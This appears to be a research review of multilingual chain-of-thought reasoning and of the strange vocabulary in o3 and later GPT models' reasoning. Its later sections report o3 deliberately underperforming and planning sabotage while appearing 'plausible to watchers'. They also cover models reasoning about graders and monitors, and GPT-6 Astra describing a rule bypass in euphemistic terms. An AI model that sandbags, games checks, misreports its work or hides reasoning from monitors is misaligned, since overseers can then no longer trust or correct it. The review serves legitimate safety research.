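R1's training also included a safety reward, which, unlike the language-consistency reward, gives the model a reason to leave certain thoughts out of its written reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the safety reward model, which DeepSeek-AI trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. It scored the whole response, including the reasoning, so a chain that discussed how to carry out a harmful request could lose reward even if the final answer refused. DeepSeek-AI wanted to catch harmful material wherever it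 appeared, which is reasonable for a model whose chains users can read.

The reply is persuasive, but it assumes that a model can do the same reasoning in either language, and M-Thinker's results suggest that this is only partly true. When a model reasons less well in Korean than in English, the two rewards conflict, and the model could satisfy both by writing Korean text that plays little part in finding the answer. The large drops in accuracy suggest that the models didn't find an easy way to do this, because changing the language of such text should have had little effect on accuracy.

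Unlike a language-consistency reward, M-Thinker's comparison with English reasoning rewards content. A chain scores higher if it contains the same intermediate results as the English one. This encourages the model to show more of its steps, but a number can appear in a chain without the model having used it. Zhang and colleagues checked the judge that scores this overlap against human ratings and found an average correlation of 0.88, which supports it as a measure of overlap between two texts but doesn't establish that either text reflects the model's computation.

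Researchers could test the objection directly on a pair of models that differ only in the language reward, like those in DeepSeek-AI's ablation. They could put misleading hints in the questions and compare how often each model's chain of thought mentions using them. DeepSeek-AI measured language consistency and benchmark scores, neither of which would show a loss of faithfulness.

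## When do reasoning models switch languages, and does it help them?

Language rewards often lower accuracy, which suggests that switching languages was helping the models, but the evidence differs for two kinds of switching. A model can abandon the language of the question for one it reasons better in, as M-Thinker's models did with Korean before their training, or it can alternate between two languages it knows well, as DeepSeek-R1 does with Chinese and English. Several experiments show that moving to a stronger language can raise accuracy, at least in small and medium-sized models. There is much less evidence that alternating helps, and most of it has a simpler explanation.

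### Where mixing rises

Wang and colleagues used two sets of problems to find out which questions lead to mixing. The first was a set of knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which the solver must work out which characters always tell the truth and which always lie. The puzzles have two to eight characters, which gives seven levels of difficulty, and the researchers translated them from English into Arabic, French, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese. The second set covered 18 subjects from multilingual MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 15 languages.

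A classifier identified the language of each line in the chains of thought. The researchers summarised the result as an entropy:

entropy = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of lines in one language, and the sum runs over all the languages. If every line is in the same language, the entropy is 0. A mixture of 50% English, 30% Chinese and 20% French has an entropy of about 1.03 with natural logarithms.

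This measure doesn't separate the two ways of switching. A model that reasons about every Hindi question entirely in English has an entropy of 0, the same as one that reasons entirely in Hindi. Wang and colleagues also describe averaging the shares over a dataset before calculating the entropy. A model that reasoned entirely in Hindi for half the questions and entirely in English for the other half would then score 0.69 without mixing languages in any chain.

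English and Chinese questions led to little mixing. DeepSeek-R1's entropy on the puzzles was 0.02 in English and 0.08 in Chinese, compared with 0.22 in Hindi and 0.48 in French. But it was also low in Arabic (0.06) and Japanese (0.01).

Mixing also increased when DeepSeek-AI fine-tuned other companies' models on examples from R1's pipeline, a process called distillation. Average entropy rose from 0.07 to 0.23 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and by less for two Qwen models. DeepSeek-AI had filtered out reasoning examples that mixed languages, and it did not apply reinforcement learning after the fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues suggest that training data mostly in English and Chinese made the models rely more on those languages when answering questions in other languages.

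Models mixed languages more on harder problems. For the distilled 70B model, entropy was 0.11 in elementary mathematics, 0.32 in high school mathematics and 0.39 in college mathematics. Entropy was also higher in science and mathematics than in the humanities, but part of that gap may come from the classifier, which labels lines that are mostly symbols as "unknown". If the entropy calculation counts "unknown" as a language, a page of algebra would appear to mix languages. The rise on the puzzles is more reliable evidence because they need few formulas.

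Because models mix languages more on harder problems, simply comparing mixed and unmixed chains makes mixing look more harmful than it is. The distilled 70B model solved 69% of the puzzles with two characters and 36% of those with eight, and it mixed languages more on the larger puzzles. Its mixed chains would therefore be wrong more often than its unmixed ones even if mixing had no effect. This may be why Xie and colleagues (2025), whom Wang and colleagues cite, found unmixed responses more accurate on logic puzzles. Comparing different models can instead make mixing look more helpful than it is, since training on correct answers may increase both accuracy and mixing without one causing the other.

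Some switches seem to happen when the model is struggling. Li and colleagues describe chains of thought in which QwQ-32B-Preview, Qwen's early reasoning model, changes language completely after a line such as "maybe there's an error in the question". They suggest the model may be clearing its mind or looking for cues in the other language, but report that it often fails to solve the problem after switching.

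### Drift into the dominant language

In *Cross-lingual Collapse*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) observed models stop using a language during training. They translated GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, into Chinese, Korean and Ukrainian. They then used GRPO to train three small instruction-tuned models on one language at a time: Llama (3 billion parameters), Qwen (1.5 billion) and HyperCLOVA-X (1.5 billion), which was built for Korean. The table shows GSM8K test results after training, with the change from before training in brackets.

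| Model and training language | Accuracy in that language | Words in that language | Accuracy in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Chinese | 69.4% (+7.4) | 94.1% (−1.4) | 83.5% (+3.4) |
| Llama, Korean | 61.3% (+14.5) | 82.4% (−8.1) | 81.6% (+1.5) |
| Llama, Ukrainian | 70.9% (+17.1) | 0.3% (−97.6) | 80.8% (+0.6) |
| Qwen, Chinese | 63.4% (+1.3) | 92.9% (+0.6) | 77.9% (+4.0) |
| Qwen, Korean | 42.2% (+3.5) | 96.1% (−2.4) | 74.1% (+0.2) |
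| Qwen, Ukrainian | 39.7% (+4.9) | 99.3% (+0.5) | 75.4% (+1.6) |
| HyperCLOVA-X, Korean | 63.2% (+2.5) | 98.2% (−0.4) | 68.0% (+3.4) |

Llama almost completely stopped writing Ukrainian. Most of the change happened between steps 100 and 250, when accuracy on the Ukrainian questions also jumped. In Park and colleagues' example, the model reasons in Ukrainian at step 100 and gets the problem wrong, then reasons in English at step 200 and gets it right.

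The last column helps explain the gain. Llama's accuracy on English questions rose by only 0.6 points, so training hardly improved its arithmetic. Before training, the model answered about 80% of English questions correctly but only 54% of Ukrainian ones. An English chain was therefore more likely to earn the reward, and each time one did, GRPO made English more probable.

In its Korean run, Llama's accuracy rose by 14.5 points while the model still wrote 82% of its words in Korean, so a large gain doesn't require a collapse. Qwen stayed in Ukrainian throughout its run but gained much less. Only one of the seven runs collapsed on this test, so the drift depends on the model as well as the language.

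Harder training problems can cause the same drift away from Korean. After 1,000 steps of training on GSM8K alone, Qwen wrote 94.3% of its words in Korean on the GSM8K test and 88.0% on the harder MATH500. When Park and colleagues added more difficult problems to the training set and trained for 2,000 steps, those shares fell to 14.5% and 2.1%, while accuracy on MATH500 rose from 25.7% to 46.7%. This comparison changes both the difficulty and the length of training. After 1,000 steps with the harder problems, the shares were still about 89% and 69%, so most of the drop came later.

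A language-consistency reward like DeepSeek's almost completely prevented the collapse in Ukrainian, but accuracy rose less than it did without the reward. Park and colleagues report this loss as almost 5 to 10 percentage points in one place and as up to about 30% of the accuracy gain in another. For Llama in Ukrainian, 30% of the gain would be about 5 points. The loss comes from reasoning in a weaker language, not from giving up alternation between languages.

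Park and colleagues call the collapse "largely irreversible" because a distilled Qwen model lost even more Korean after another round of GRPO on Korean questions. But they don't mention a language reward in that run, and without one the training still favoured whichever language gave more correct answers. M-Thinker's stricter rule brought a distilled 7B model back to the question's language almost every time. Drift therefore seems reversible when the language reward is strong enough, though all the models Park and colleagues trained were small.

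### Restricting the script

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of the reasoning language without further training. Before the model drew each token of its chain, they set the probability of every token in a forbidden script to zero. They restricted scripts rather than languages because a program can tell Arabic letters from Latin ones with certainty, whereas English and French share many tokens. They did not restrict the final answer. The table gives average accuracy on the puzzles for three distilled models with 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters.

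| Question language | No restriction | Own script only | Latin only | Chinese characters only | Latin and Chinese characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 31% | 29% | 45% | 41% | 40% |
| Hindi | 35% | 5% | 59% | 39% | 57% |
| Japanese | 32% | 33% | 53% | 31% | 45% |
| English | 83% | 82% | 82% | 57% | 82% |
| French | 70% | 71% | 71% | 51% | 71% |
| Chinese | 66% | 65% | 56% | 65% | 66% |

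Models did much better on Hindi questions when they had to reason in Latin script, which presumably meant English. The 70B model rose from 33% to 71%. Unrestricted reasoning, where models could mix languages freely, scored 24 points below Latin script alone. Allowing both Latin and Chinese characters didn't improve on Latin alone, so these models gained from using one strong language consistently.

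The Chinese row is the closest test of alternation between two strong languages. Banning Latin script there ruled out English and lowered scores by about one point on average. The French row can't test mixing with English, because a French chain limited to Latin script can still switch to English.

One result contradicts Wang and colleagues' conclusion that including the question's own script gives worse results. On Arabic questions, the 32B model scored 35% without restriction but 81% when restricted to Arabic and Chinese characters, far more than with either script alone. The other two models scored 31% and 38% under the same rule. This could be a real benefit of mixing, but a jump this large in only one of three models needs to be replicated before we can conclude that.

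The restriction itself can also do harm, because it removes tokens the model would have chosen and makes it continue from text it wouldn't have written. The 70B model solved only 3% of the Hindi puzzles in Hindi script, which seems too low for weak Hindi alone to explain.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used a gentler method. They started the chain of thought with a short sentence in the target language, such as the German for "By request, I will begin to think in German", and let the model continue freely. They compared this with asking for the language in the prompt, an instruction that models often failed to follow.

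With the opening sentence, the same distilled 70B model wrote 73% of its reasoning sentences in Hindi and answered 75% of Hindi MMLU questions correctly. When it was only asked to use Hindi, it wrote 4% in Hindi and scored 65%. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Wang and colleagues, because multiple-choice questions are easier to guess than puzzles, but they make it likely that the ban on other scripts accounted for part of the failure in Hindi.

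Smaller models often did lose accuracy under the gentler method. A distilled 14B model fell from 56% to 34% in Bengali, and a 7B model from 21% to 4% in Swahili. Random guessing among four options would give 25%, so the 7B model probably often failed to produce a usable answer. Zhao and colleagues also cut chains short and inserted errors to see whether the answers changed. Models relied more on their chains in languages other than English, and larger models relied on them less.

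The benefit of switching to a stronger language may shrink as models improve. Without any restriction, the full DeepSeek-R1 solved at least 88% of the Hindi puzzles at every difficulty level, which leaves little room for a change of script to help.

Wang and colleagues also examined the distilled models with the logit lens, which shows the token a model would predict if its computation stopped at an intermediate layer. For Hindi puzzles, the 70B model's top prediction was mostly in Latin script until the final layers, where Hindi script appeared. As the puzzles got harder, Latin script became more common both in these intermediate predictions and in the written chain of thought.

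For Arabic and Hindi questions in three models, the correlation across difficulty levels between script use in the layers and in the chain ranged from 0.72 to almost 1. This is consistent with the idea that a model switches to English because much of its processing already favours English. However, each correlation is based on only seven difficulty levels, and some agreement is inevitable because the last layers produce the chain's text.

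### Alternation between Chinese and English

Li and colleagues studied switching between languages more directly, first examining when in training it appears. The table shows their results for Alibaba's Qwen models on Chinese versions of the MATH500 problems.

| Model | Responses with a switch | Average tokens between switches |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (base model) | 14.8% | 668 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (instructed model) | 8.8% | 1,987 |
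| QwQ-32B-Preview (reasoning model) | 77.4% | 217 |
| QwQ-32B (later reasoning model) | 29.2% | 586 |

Language mixing fell when the base model was instruction-tuned and rose again in the reasoning models. Li and colleagues attribute the rise to reinforcement learning on correct answers, but call this preliminary because the reasoning models also had other training. Reasoning models also write more, which gives them more chances to switch. Per token, the QwQ preview switched about three times as often as the base model, and the later QwQ model switched only slightly more often than the base model.

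They also followed a 1.5B distilled model through further training with GRPO. The share of responses containing a language switch rose from 25% at the start to 100% by step 1,800. Mixed responses initially scored 0.44 on average and single-language ones 0.28, so GRPO would have made mixing more common. Li and colleagues say mixed responses consistently scored higher, but at step 1,200 they scored 0.56, below the 0.61 for single-language responses.

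The samples were probably small. Every percentage the researchers report for this model is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests 64 responses at each step and only nine in a single language at step 1,200. The questions were also in English, and in the researchers' other tests two larger distilled models never switched languages on English questions. The researchers don't explain the difference.

Li and colleagues tested whether language mixing improves answers by blocking English tokens in QwQ-32B-Preview's responses to Chinese questions. Accuracy on MATH500 fell by 5.6 percentage points, or 28 of the 500 problems, a drop unlikely to be due to chance (paired test, p = 0.0017). But on Gaokao Cloze, a set of 118 fill-in-the-blank problems from the Chinese college entrance exam, the model did better when it could use only Chinese.

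The model's results on English questions help reconcile the two findings. On MATH500, it scored 92.6% on English questions, 90.6% on Chinese questions when free to mix languages, and about 85% on Chinese questions when restricted to Chinese. On Gaokao Cloze, it scored 84.3% on English questions, 87.7% on Chinese questions with free mixing, and more than that when restricted to Chinese. On both tests, the mixing score fell between the other two. This would happen if switching to English only gave the model some of its English ability, which helps on MATH500 and hurts on Gaokao Cloze. Mixing would show a benefit of its own only if it beat the better of the two single-language scores.

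Blocking English may also have lowered the MATH500 score for reasons unrelated to language. QwQ-32B-Preview switched in most of its Chinese responses, so the block repeatedly forced it away from what it would normally write. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such a hard constraint may reduce performance by itself. A useful control would block equally common behavior within Chinese, such as the use of certain frequent words that have close synonyms, and measure how much accuracy falls. The score on Gaokao Cloze improved, so the constraint isn't always harmful overall, but this doesn't show how much harm it did on MATH500.

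In a finer test, Li and colleagues changed one switch at a time. They either prevented a switch that the model was about to make or forced one where it could plausibly have continued in either language, then compared the model's final answers with and without the switch. At 79% of the 2,144 positions in their MATH500 test set, the switch made no difference to whether the answer was correct. It helped at 11% and hurt at 10%.

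That near-balance gives little support to the idea that individual switches are a useful strategy. Changing any single token can alter the rest of a long chain of thought, so some answers would flip in each direction even if language were irrelevant. Replacing a word with a synonym in the same language would show how often that happens.

Li and colleagues argue that helpful switches are still predictable. They trained a probe, a small network that takes the model's internal activations as input, to predict whether a switch would help or hurt. They then used its predictions to block or force switches during generation. Averaged over five random splits of the data into training and test problems, accuracy rose by 1.62 points on MATH500 and 2.92 on Gaokao Cloze.

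These are small gains on small test sets. A fifth of Gaokao Cloze is about 24 problems, so a gain of 2.92 points is less than one extra correct answer in each fifth. The probe's score for choosing the right switches was also almost zero on that dataset (0.00014, with a standard deviation of 0.0040), though accuracy rose more there than on MATH500. If the probe could barely distinguish good switches from bad ones, its predictions probably don't explain the gain. The MATH500 result is somewhat better supported, but the gain is fewer than two extra correct answers per hundred problems.

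### Accurate, even and dense mixing

*Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (Lin and Jurgens, 2026) studies subjects besides mathematics and languages besides Chinese and English. Its CORE collection has about 7,000 chains of thought from 15 models, in response to questions in 18 languages. The models reasoned mainly in English on most non-English questions, but often reasoned mainly in Chinese on questions in Arabic, Hindi and Thai. They also tended to quote part of the question in its original language and then discuss it in another.

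They measured how evenly a chain used its languages and how often it switched between them:

M-Index = (1 − Σp²) / ((N − 1) × Σp²)

I-Index = language changes between neighbouring tokens / (number of tokens − 1)

N is the number of languages and p is the share of tokens in each. Suppose a chain has 50 Chinese tokens followed by 50 English ones. Its M-Index is 1, the maximum, because the languages have equal shares. Its I-Index is 1/99, because the language switches once. If the chain alternated languages at every token, both indices would be 1.

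Lin and Jurgens then fine-tuned three reasoning models in 120 different ways and analysed 80,532 responses from the original and fine-tuned versions. The questions were in seven languages, including Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba. Their statistical model estimates how each feature goes with a correct answer:

| Feature of the chain | Change in log odds of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| Mainly English, compared with mainly the question's language | +0.43 |
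| More accurate choice of words when switching | +0.18 |
| More even mix of languages (M-Index) | +0.18 |
| Denser switching (I-Index) | −0.10 |
| More fluent switching | −0.07 |

A change of +0.43 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 1.5. If the chance of a correct answer is otherwise 50%, it is about 61% when the model reasons mainly in English. This is the largest effect, and it again suggests that models benefit from reasoning in a language they are strong in.

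The effect of dense switching is less certain. In the original 7,000 chains, Lin and Jurgens found no significant relationship between switching density and accuracy. The negative relationship appeared only in the larger set, which came almost entirely from models they had fine-tuned.

None of these figures shows that a style of mixing causes correct answers. The analysis adjusts for differences between models, languages and questions, but a chain may start switching rapidly because it has already gone wrong, and accurate word choice may only reflect that the model understood the question. Another language model judged both accuracy and fluency. Its fluency scores correlated at only 0.45 with reference scores from another dataset, so the odd negative result for fluency is hard to interpret.

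The fine-tuning provides some experimental evidence. Training on ordinary sentence translation into English, without reasoning examples, made word choice more accurate and switching less dense. It also raised accuracy by 1.7 points (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 3.11) in the languages with the least training data. Training on examples of mixed reasoning changed almost none of the switching patterns. Lin and Jurgens attribute part of the gain to better switching, but translation training also teaches a model to understand the question, which could raise accuracy however it reasons.

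*Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026) tested models on questions that mixed two languages. Performance fell by about 11% on average, but by less when the mixing was denser. This relationship with density differs from the one found in chains of thought, but the results don't contradict each other, because understanding a mixed question is a different task from choosing when to switch languages.

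### Fewer tokens per idea

A common explanation for switching is that some ideas take fewer tokens in one language than in another. Li and colleagues suggest this is why the English word "undefined" appears in a Chinese chain, where it takes one token fewer than either usual Chinese equivalent. A shorter chain takes less compute to produce and leaves more room for reasoning.

Switching languages saves too few tokens to matter much. QwQ-32B-Preview averaged 7.22 switches and 2,093 tokens per Chinese MATH500 question, so even if every switch saved one token, the response would be only about 0.3% shorter. Rewarding correct answers also doesn't favour shorter chains unless developers add a length penalty or the model reaches its token limit.

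The direction of switching also doesn't fit well with brevity as the main cause, since models should then move towards the language that gives shorter chains. QwQ-32B-Preview's responses to English questions were slightly longer than those to Chinese questions on MATH500 and much longer on Gaokao Cloze (2,474 tokens against 1,517). They were shorter only on AIME 2024, where the model also did much better in English. Yet on MATH500 it switched languages in most of its responses to Chinese questions and in only 0.6% of those to English ones. Whole responses differ in content as well as wording, so a better test would translate each switched phrase and count the tokens in both versions.

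Precision and familiarity better explain the switches on individual words. Li and colleagues note that one Chinese equivalent of "undefined" can also mean "meaningless", and the other can suggest that something has yet to be defined. They also cite "Pythagorean identity" and "polynomial long division", technical terms that the model has probably seen more often in English. Other switches are stock phrases, such as "wait a minute" at the start of a Chinese sentence or "Final Answer" at the end of a Chinese solution. The model may have learned these from fine-tuning examples. "Final Answer" doesn't shorten the text when it follows a Chinese sentence that has already given the answer.

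## What is unusual about the vocabulary of o3 and its successors?

The odd words in o3's chains of thought are nearly all English, so a language detector would miss them. Many of the known examples come from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), the study by Apollo Research and OpenAI that contains the "disclaim disclaim vantage" passage. The researchers gave o3 tasks on which it might gain by deceiving people, then read its reasoning. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) reprints several passages and some word counts from the study.

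### Private senses, clipped notes and loops

Some words have a private sense that a reader can work out from context. In one passage, o3 considers making poor predictions on purpose and adds that "we also want to appear plausible to watchers—they might run tests". 1a3orn takes the watchers to be people who may be looking at the chain of thought. A reader could infer most of this from the mention of tests and the aim of appearing plausible.

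It's debatable how private this sense of "watchers" is. One commenter under the post thinks it sounds religious, like stories about beings who police people's thoughts. Another replies that the word's basic meaning is enough, because anyone writing down their thoughts might consider that someone could read them. On that view, "watchers" has its usual meaning here, though it's a slightly odd choice of word.

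The grammar is often clipped. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), an OpenAI post by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, gives examples from a version of o3 that had not yet had any safety training. The model leaves out the subject, as in "Better abide by" an instruction, and uses "Myself" for "I", as in "Myself want to pass". Schoen has compared chains of thought from this stage to the notes he types on his phone, in a shorthand that developed over time and that other people probably couldn't read.

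The text stops making sense in the loops. One passage runs "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade" and then repeats "overshadows", "illusion" and "disclaim" more than ten times. Another starts as clipped but readable reasoning about whether people could tell that the model had answered wrongly on purpose. It then shrinks to short clauses that repeat the same few words, such as "they vantage—they escalate—they disclaim". The loop ends with "Ok I'm going insane", then "Let's step back". The model then reasons in plain English that it did hold back and that its answer will have to show this.

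The same strange word can appear in both readable and unreadable passages. In one of OpenAI's examples, o3 writes that people "can inspect vantage of conversation", where "vantage" seems to mean something like "view", and "parted of conversation", which is evidently "part of the conversation". Neither word has an obvious meaning in the loops. Readability therefore depends on the surrounding sentence, so a list of strange words isn't enough to judge it.

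Familiarity also helps in reading these chains. A contributor to the discussion *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3* writes that o3's chains could look "deranged" on first reading, but that a trained monitor could find the information in them. This is one person's impression, and it probably fits the clipped passages better than the loops.

### How common the words are

To find unusual words, the researchers on the anti-scheming study compared how often each word appears in o3's chains with how often it appears in general web text:

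frequency ratio = share of words in the chains / share of words in web text

1a3orn reports that "marinade" was 8,344 times as common as in ordinary text when o3 was solving science questions, and 6,943 times as common in the alignment tests, which looked for deception and similar behaviour. The increase may be even larger for "overshadow". A participant in a later discussion reads the study's chart as showing that word at up to 60,000 times its normal frequency on the science questions.

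OpenAI gives the source of the web text only as "Tatman 2017", presumably a list of word frequencies. The list may derive from the Google Web Trillion Word Corpus, which is also the source of the word counts Norvig describes in *Natural Language Corpus Data*.

A word with a ratio in the thousands can still make up a small share of the chains. If "marinade" makes up one in every 10 million words of web text, a ratio of 8,344 would put it at about one word in 1,200 in the chains. If it makes up one in a million, the same ratio would put it at about one in 120. Rare words reach high ratios most easily, so a high ratio is better evidence that a word is out of place than that much of the text is strange.

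Web text is also an imperfect comparison. Any chain of thought about science would contain far more technical terms than the average web page, so some high ratios would be expected. That doesn't explain the high ratio for "marinade", which web pages presumably use mostly for cooking. Still, comparing o3 with other reasoning models on the same questions would be more informative. People who have read many chains of thought from DeepSeek and Qwen models report that those models don't share this vocabulary, but these readers have not published counts.

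A sceptic in the later discussion suspected that outsiders were seeing perhaps the strangest one in a thousand of OpenAI's chains. After another participant pointed to the word counts, the sceptic accepted that the odd words were very common but maintained that the passages in circulation had been selected. Schoen replied that the study almost always paired chosen examples with random ones.

The method can't detect a common word used with a new meaning. OpenAI needed extensive manual review to notice o3's unusual use of "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator", whereas words such as "disclaim" and "overshadows" were easier to spot.

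### Were the words meant to hide something?

1a3orn uses the two figures for "marinade" to argue against the idea that o3 used strange words to hide its plans from people, a natural suspicion because the tests involved deception. If the word served to hide plans, it should be more common in the alignment tests, where there are plans to hide and a person is likely to be checking. It was about 20% more common on the science questions.

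The choice of web corpus doesn't affect this comparison, because both ratios divide by the same web frequency. But 1a3orn acknowledges that the comparison wouldn't detect obscurity in a model that was equally obscure everywhere. That would take remarkable consistency, and 1a3orn considers it unlikely.

The passages themselves give another reason for doubt. Just before it mentions the watchers, o3 writes that it "can sabotage in more direct way". A model trying to hide its intentions would presumably disguise the word "sabotage" first. The incriminating part of the second loop is also in readable English, and the repeated words add nothing to it.

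1a3orn also sees no way for concealment to develop unless training acts on the contents of the chain, and thinks most developers avoid such training. This argument is weaker for o3, because Schoen says its safety training included supervised fine-tuning on chains of thought. The frequency argument doesn't assume that developers avoid training on the chain, but it rests mainly on one word and two sets of questions. It is good evidence about "marinade" and similar words, but it doesn't show that o3 never hid anything.

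### Changes during o3's training

OpenAI tracked o3 through part of its capability training, the reinforcement learning that came before any safety training. The post reporting this is about metagaming, its term for reasoning about grading or oversight outside the scenario the model was given. For example, a model playing a game is metagaming if it reasons about whether a hidden program will check its moves.

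The researchers took saved versions of the model from different points in training and ran them on five of the anti-scheming tests. They sorted the uses of "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" by whether each referred to something inside or outside the scenario. In a game, for example, "scoreboard" could mean the display of the players' points or a grader that the model imagines behind the test.

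Early in this training, o3 rarely used any of the four words. Later it used them more often, and more of the uses referred to something outside the scenario. OpenAI concludes that the meaning of the same term changed during training.

That may be partly a change of subject. Over the same training, the model went from explicitly recognising an alignment test in 2% of its responses to such tests to doing so in 20.6%. If a model writes about graders more often, any word that can mean a grader will refer to one more often, even if the word's meanings stay the same. This is a plausible alternative explanation for "reward", which has an established technical sense, and for "watchers". It's less convincing for "aggregator", which few readers would take to mean an overseer without an explanation. A clearer test would be to collect only the passages about graders and check whether the words for them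 changed.

Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise in metagaming. In a test where the model could falsify safety logs, metagaming increased steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same.

GPT-5 seemed to give "Redwood" an even broader private meaning, using it for almost anything related to AI safety or evaluations. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, noticed that GPT-5 sometimes realised it was being evaluated but attributed the evaluation to the wrong organisation, such as the AI safety group Redwood Research. This may not have been an error if GPT-5 was using the word in its broader sense.

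The model in OpenAI's study also used the word "Redwood", more often than it used "OpenAI". The meaning varied but usually had to do with deception, evaluation or alignment, so a person who took the word only as a name would misread many of these passages. OpenAI plots the word's rate for each test, and one reader of the chart puts the highest at about 0.35 per 1,000 tokens, or roughly one use in every 2,900 tokens.

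The loops seem to have come later. Schoen at first thought that capability training had caused all of the degraded text. He changed his mind after he gained access to versions of o3 from before its safety training, because their chains didn't have the same extreme repetition of "disclaim" and "illusions". He now attributes the loops largely to safety training.

OpenAI's early samples support this order of events. They already include "vantage", "parted" and "illusions", three of the words that later fill the loops, but each appears only once or twice in a sentence. Safety training therefore didn't introduce these words, though it may have made the model repeat them.

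This result is surprising because fine-tuning on chosen examples usually makes text more readable. It also needs more support, since Schoen describes what he saw in the transcripts but gives no count of loops before and after safety training. He also notes that the comparison doesn't prove that such training must damage legibility. Another reader accepted that the early samples had no loops but still found them much harder to follow than chains from any other developer's model.

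Safety training also affected how often metagaming appeared, which is where OpenAI found the words with changed senses. Between late capability training and the released model, the share of responses with metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% in the log test. In a test built around an impossible coding task, the share barely changed, from 62.1% to 58.3%. It rose from 23.5% to 54.5% in a test that gave the model a reason to underperform. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model in the log test stopped thinking about oversight or only stopped writing about it.

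### How little outsiders can read

Few people outside OpenAI have seen many of these chains. Ordinary users get summaries, and the public sees the raw text mainly in excerpts that OpenAI and outside evaluators choose to publish. Apollo, one of these evaluators, had no access to the chains of GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, and could read those of its successor, GPT-6 Astra, for only two days.

OpenAI's GPT-OSS models are a partial exception because their weights are public, so anyone can run them and read their full chains of thought. The essay *What Is Reasoning* describes these chains as ordinary text that "sounds really funny". But GPT-OSS is a separate line of models, so its chains can't show how o3 or the main GPT-5 models reason.

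### GPT-5 and the Codex models

The excerpts that METR published from its tests of GPT-5 contain "marinade", "illusions" and "overshadow", the same odd words that appear in o3's chains of thought. Excerpts from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later programming model, contain at least "marinade" and "illusions". Separate training runs are unlikely to have arrived at the same words independently, so the later models probably inherited them somehow.

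GPT-5 also has habits that readers hadn't noticed in o3. It sometimes writes an empty pair of quotation marks where a word should be, as in 'But the illusions of "".' Elsewhere it produces long rows of dots. A commenter under 1a3orn's post counted them and found that nearly every block had exactly 16, which would rule out the model using the dots to count something. But METR had cut some dots and spaces for brevity, so the number may come from METR's editing rather than from the model.

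The evidence for GPT-5.2 is more limited. A research paper on whether models can control their reasoning includes two chains from GPT-5.2, which have the clipped style but none of o3's strange words. Two chains are too few to show that the model had stopped using those words.

For GPT-5.3-Codex, the evidence concerns language mixing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, includes figures from Apollo for the share of reasoning tokens in non-Latin scripts:

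| Model | Non-Latin share of reasoning tokens | Per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.016% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 Robin Alpha | 0.012% | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.55% | 5.5 |

The share for GPT-5.3-Codex is about 34 times that for GPT-5. It falls between the shares of non-Chinese tokens that Li and colleagues found for DeepSeek-R1 and R1-Zero on Chinese math questions. The measurements differ too much to rank the models, but they suggest that language mixing in GPT-5.3-Codex was no longer negligible.

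Apollo reports that the foreign words often make sense as substitutes for English ones. A reader could therefore translate them, which isn't possible with "marinade" in a loop. The foreign words were also more frequent when the reasoning degraded into repetitive loops. So the average of 0.55% may combine a low rate in normal reasoning with a much higher one in loops, but the card doesn't give separate rates.

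The count is also limited to scripts, so it would miss a switch into French or Vietnamese, which use the Latin alphabet. The card doesn't explain how Apollo treated Greek letters in formulas. The figures come from tests of deception and sabotage, so the rate in everyday programming could be quite different.

### From GPT-5.4 to GPT-6 Astra

Around the time of GPT-5.4, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* still described the reasoning of current models as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". This could be true despite the strange vocabulary, because the monitor is usually another language model that only has to detect signs of misbehaviour, not understand every word.

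Schoen has described the chains of newer models in the GPT-5 line as much closer in tone to a helpful assistant. He suspects that some training pressure on the chains caused this. OpenAI says it is committed to not applying such pressure directly to the chains of its frontier reasoning models. Without raw transcripts or a full account of the training data, outsiders can't tell whether the language became more ordinary by itself or because of that data.

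OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is substantially less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. In the tests, a second model reads Astra's chain of thought and answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a hint changed its answer. This monitor did worse mostly because Astra wrote shorter chains that left out the evidence, and more of its chains were empty or nearly so. The drop is therefore not a sign that the language had become stranger.

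When OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length, the gap largely closed in three of the tests. It remained in two others, one on destructive actions and one on health questions that included a patient's opinion. In those two tests, the conditions had influenced Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain seemed unrelated to those conditions, so such a chain can be unfaithful even when it is readable.

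One of OpenAI's comments does concern wording. When Astra found a way around the rules of an impossible coding task, it often described this as normal reorganisation of the code, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol more openly wrote of bypassing the constraint. OpenAI calls Astra's wording "somewhat more ambiguous and less legible". Astra's descriptions are euphemisms in ordinary English and have little in common with the unusual uses of "overshadow" and "marinade".

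"Legible" also has a broader meaning in the card than in most discussions of o3. Text counts as legible if it reveals what the model did, however strange the vocabulary. OpenAI credits Astra with better legibility in two tests because its final answers more often mentioned the hint the model had used.

The card prints a few short chains, enough for a rough comparison of style. GPT-5.5 writes "Need follow weird instruction", and GPT-5.6 Sol writes "We need need comply", so both keep o3's clipped grammar. Astra uses complete sentences, such as "The room is quiet and simple." None of these samples contains o3's odd words.

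These examples are poor evidence of how the models normally write, however, because in each one the model was responding to an instruction about its chain of thought. Astra wrote about a quiet room when it was asked about an official's nickname and told to think about anything except the question. Its chain of thought described a sunlit desk and a mug, but it still answered correctly.

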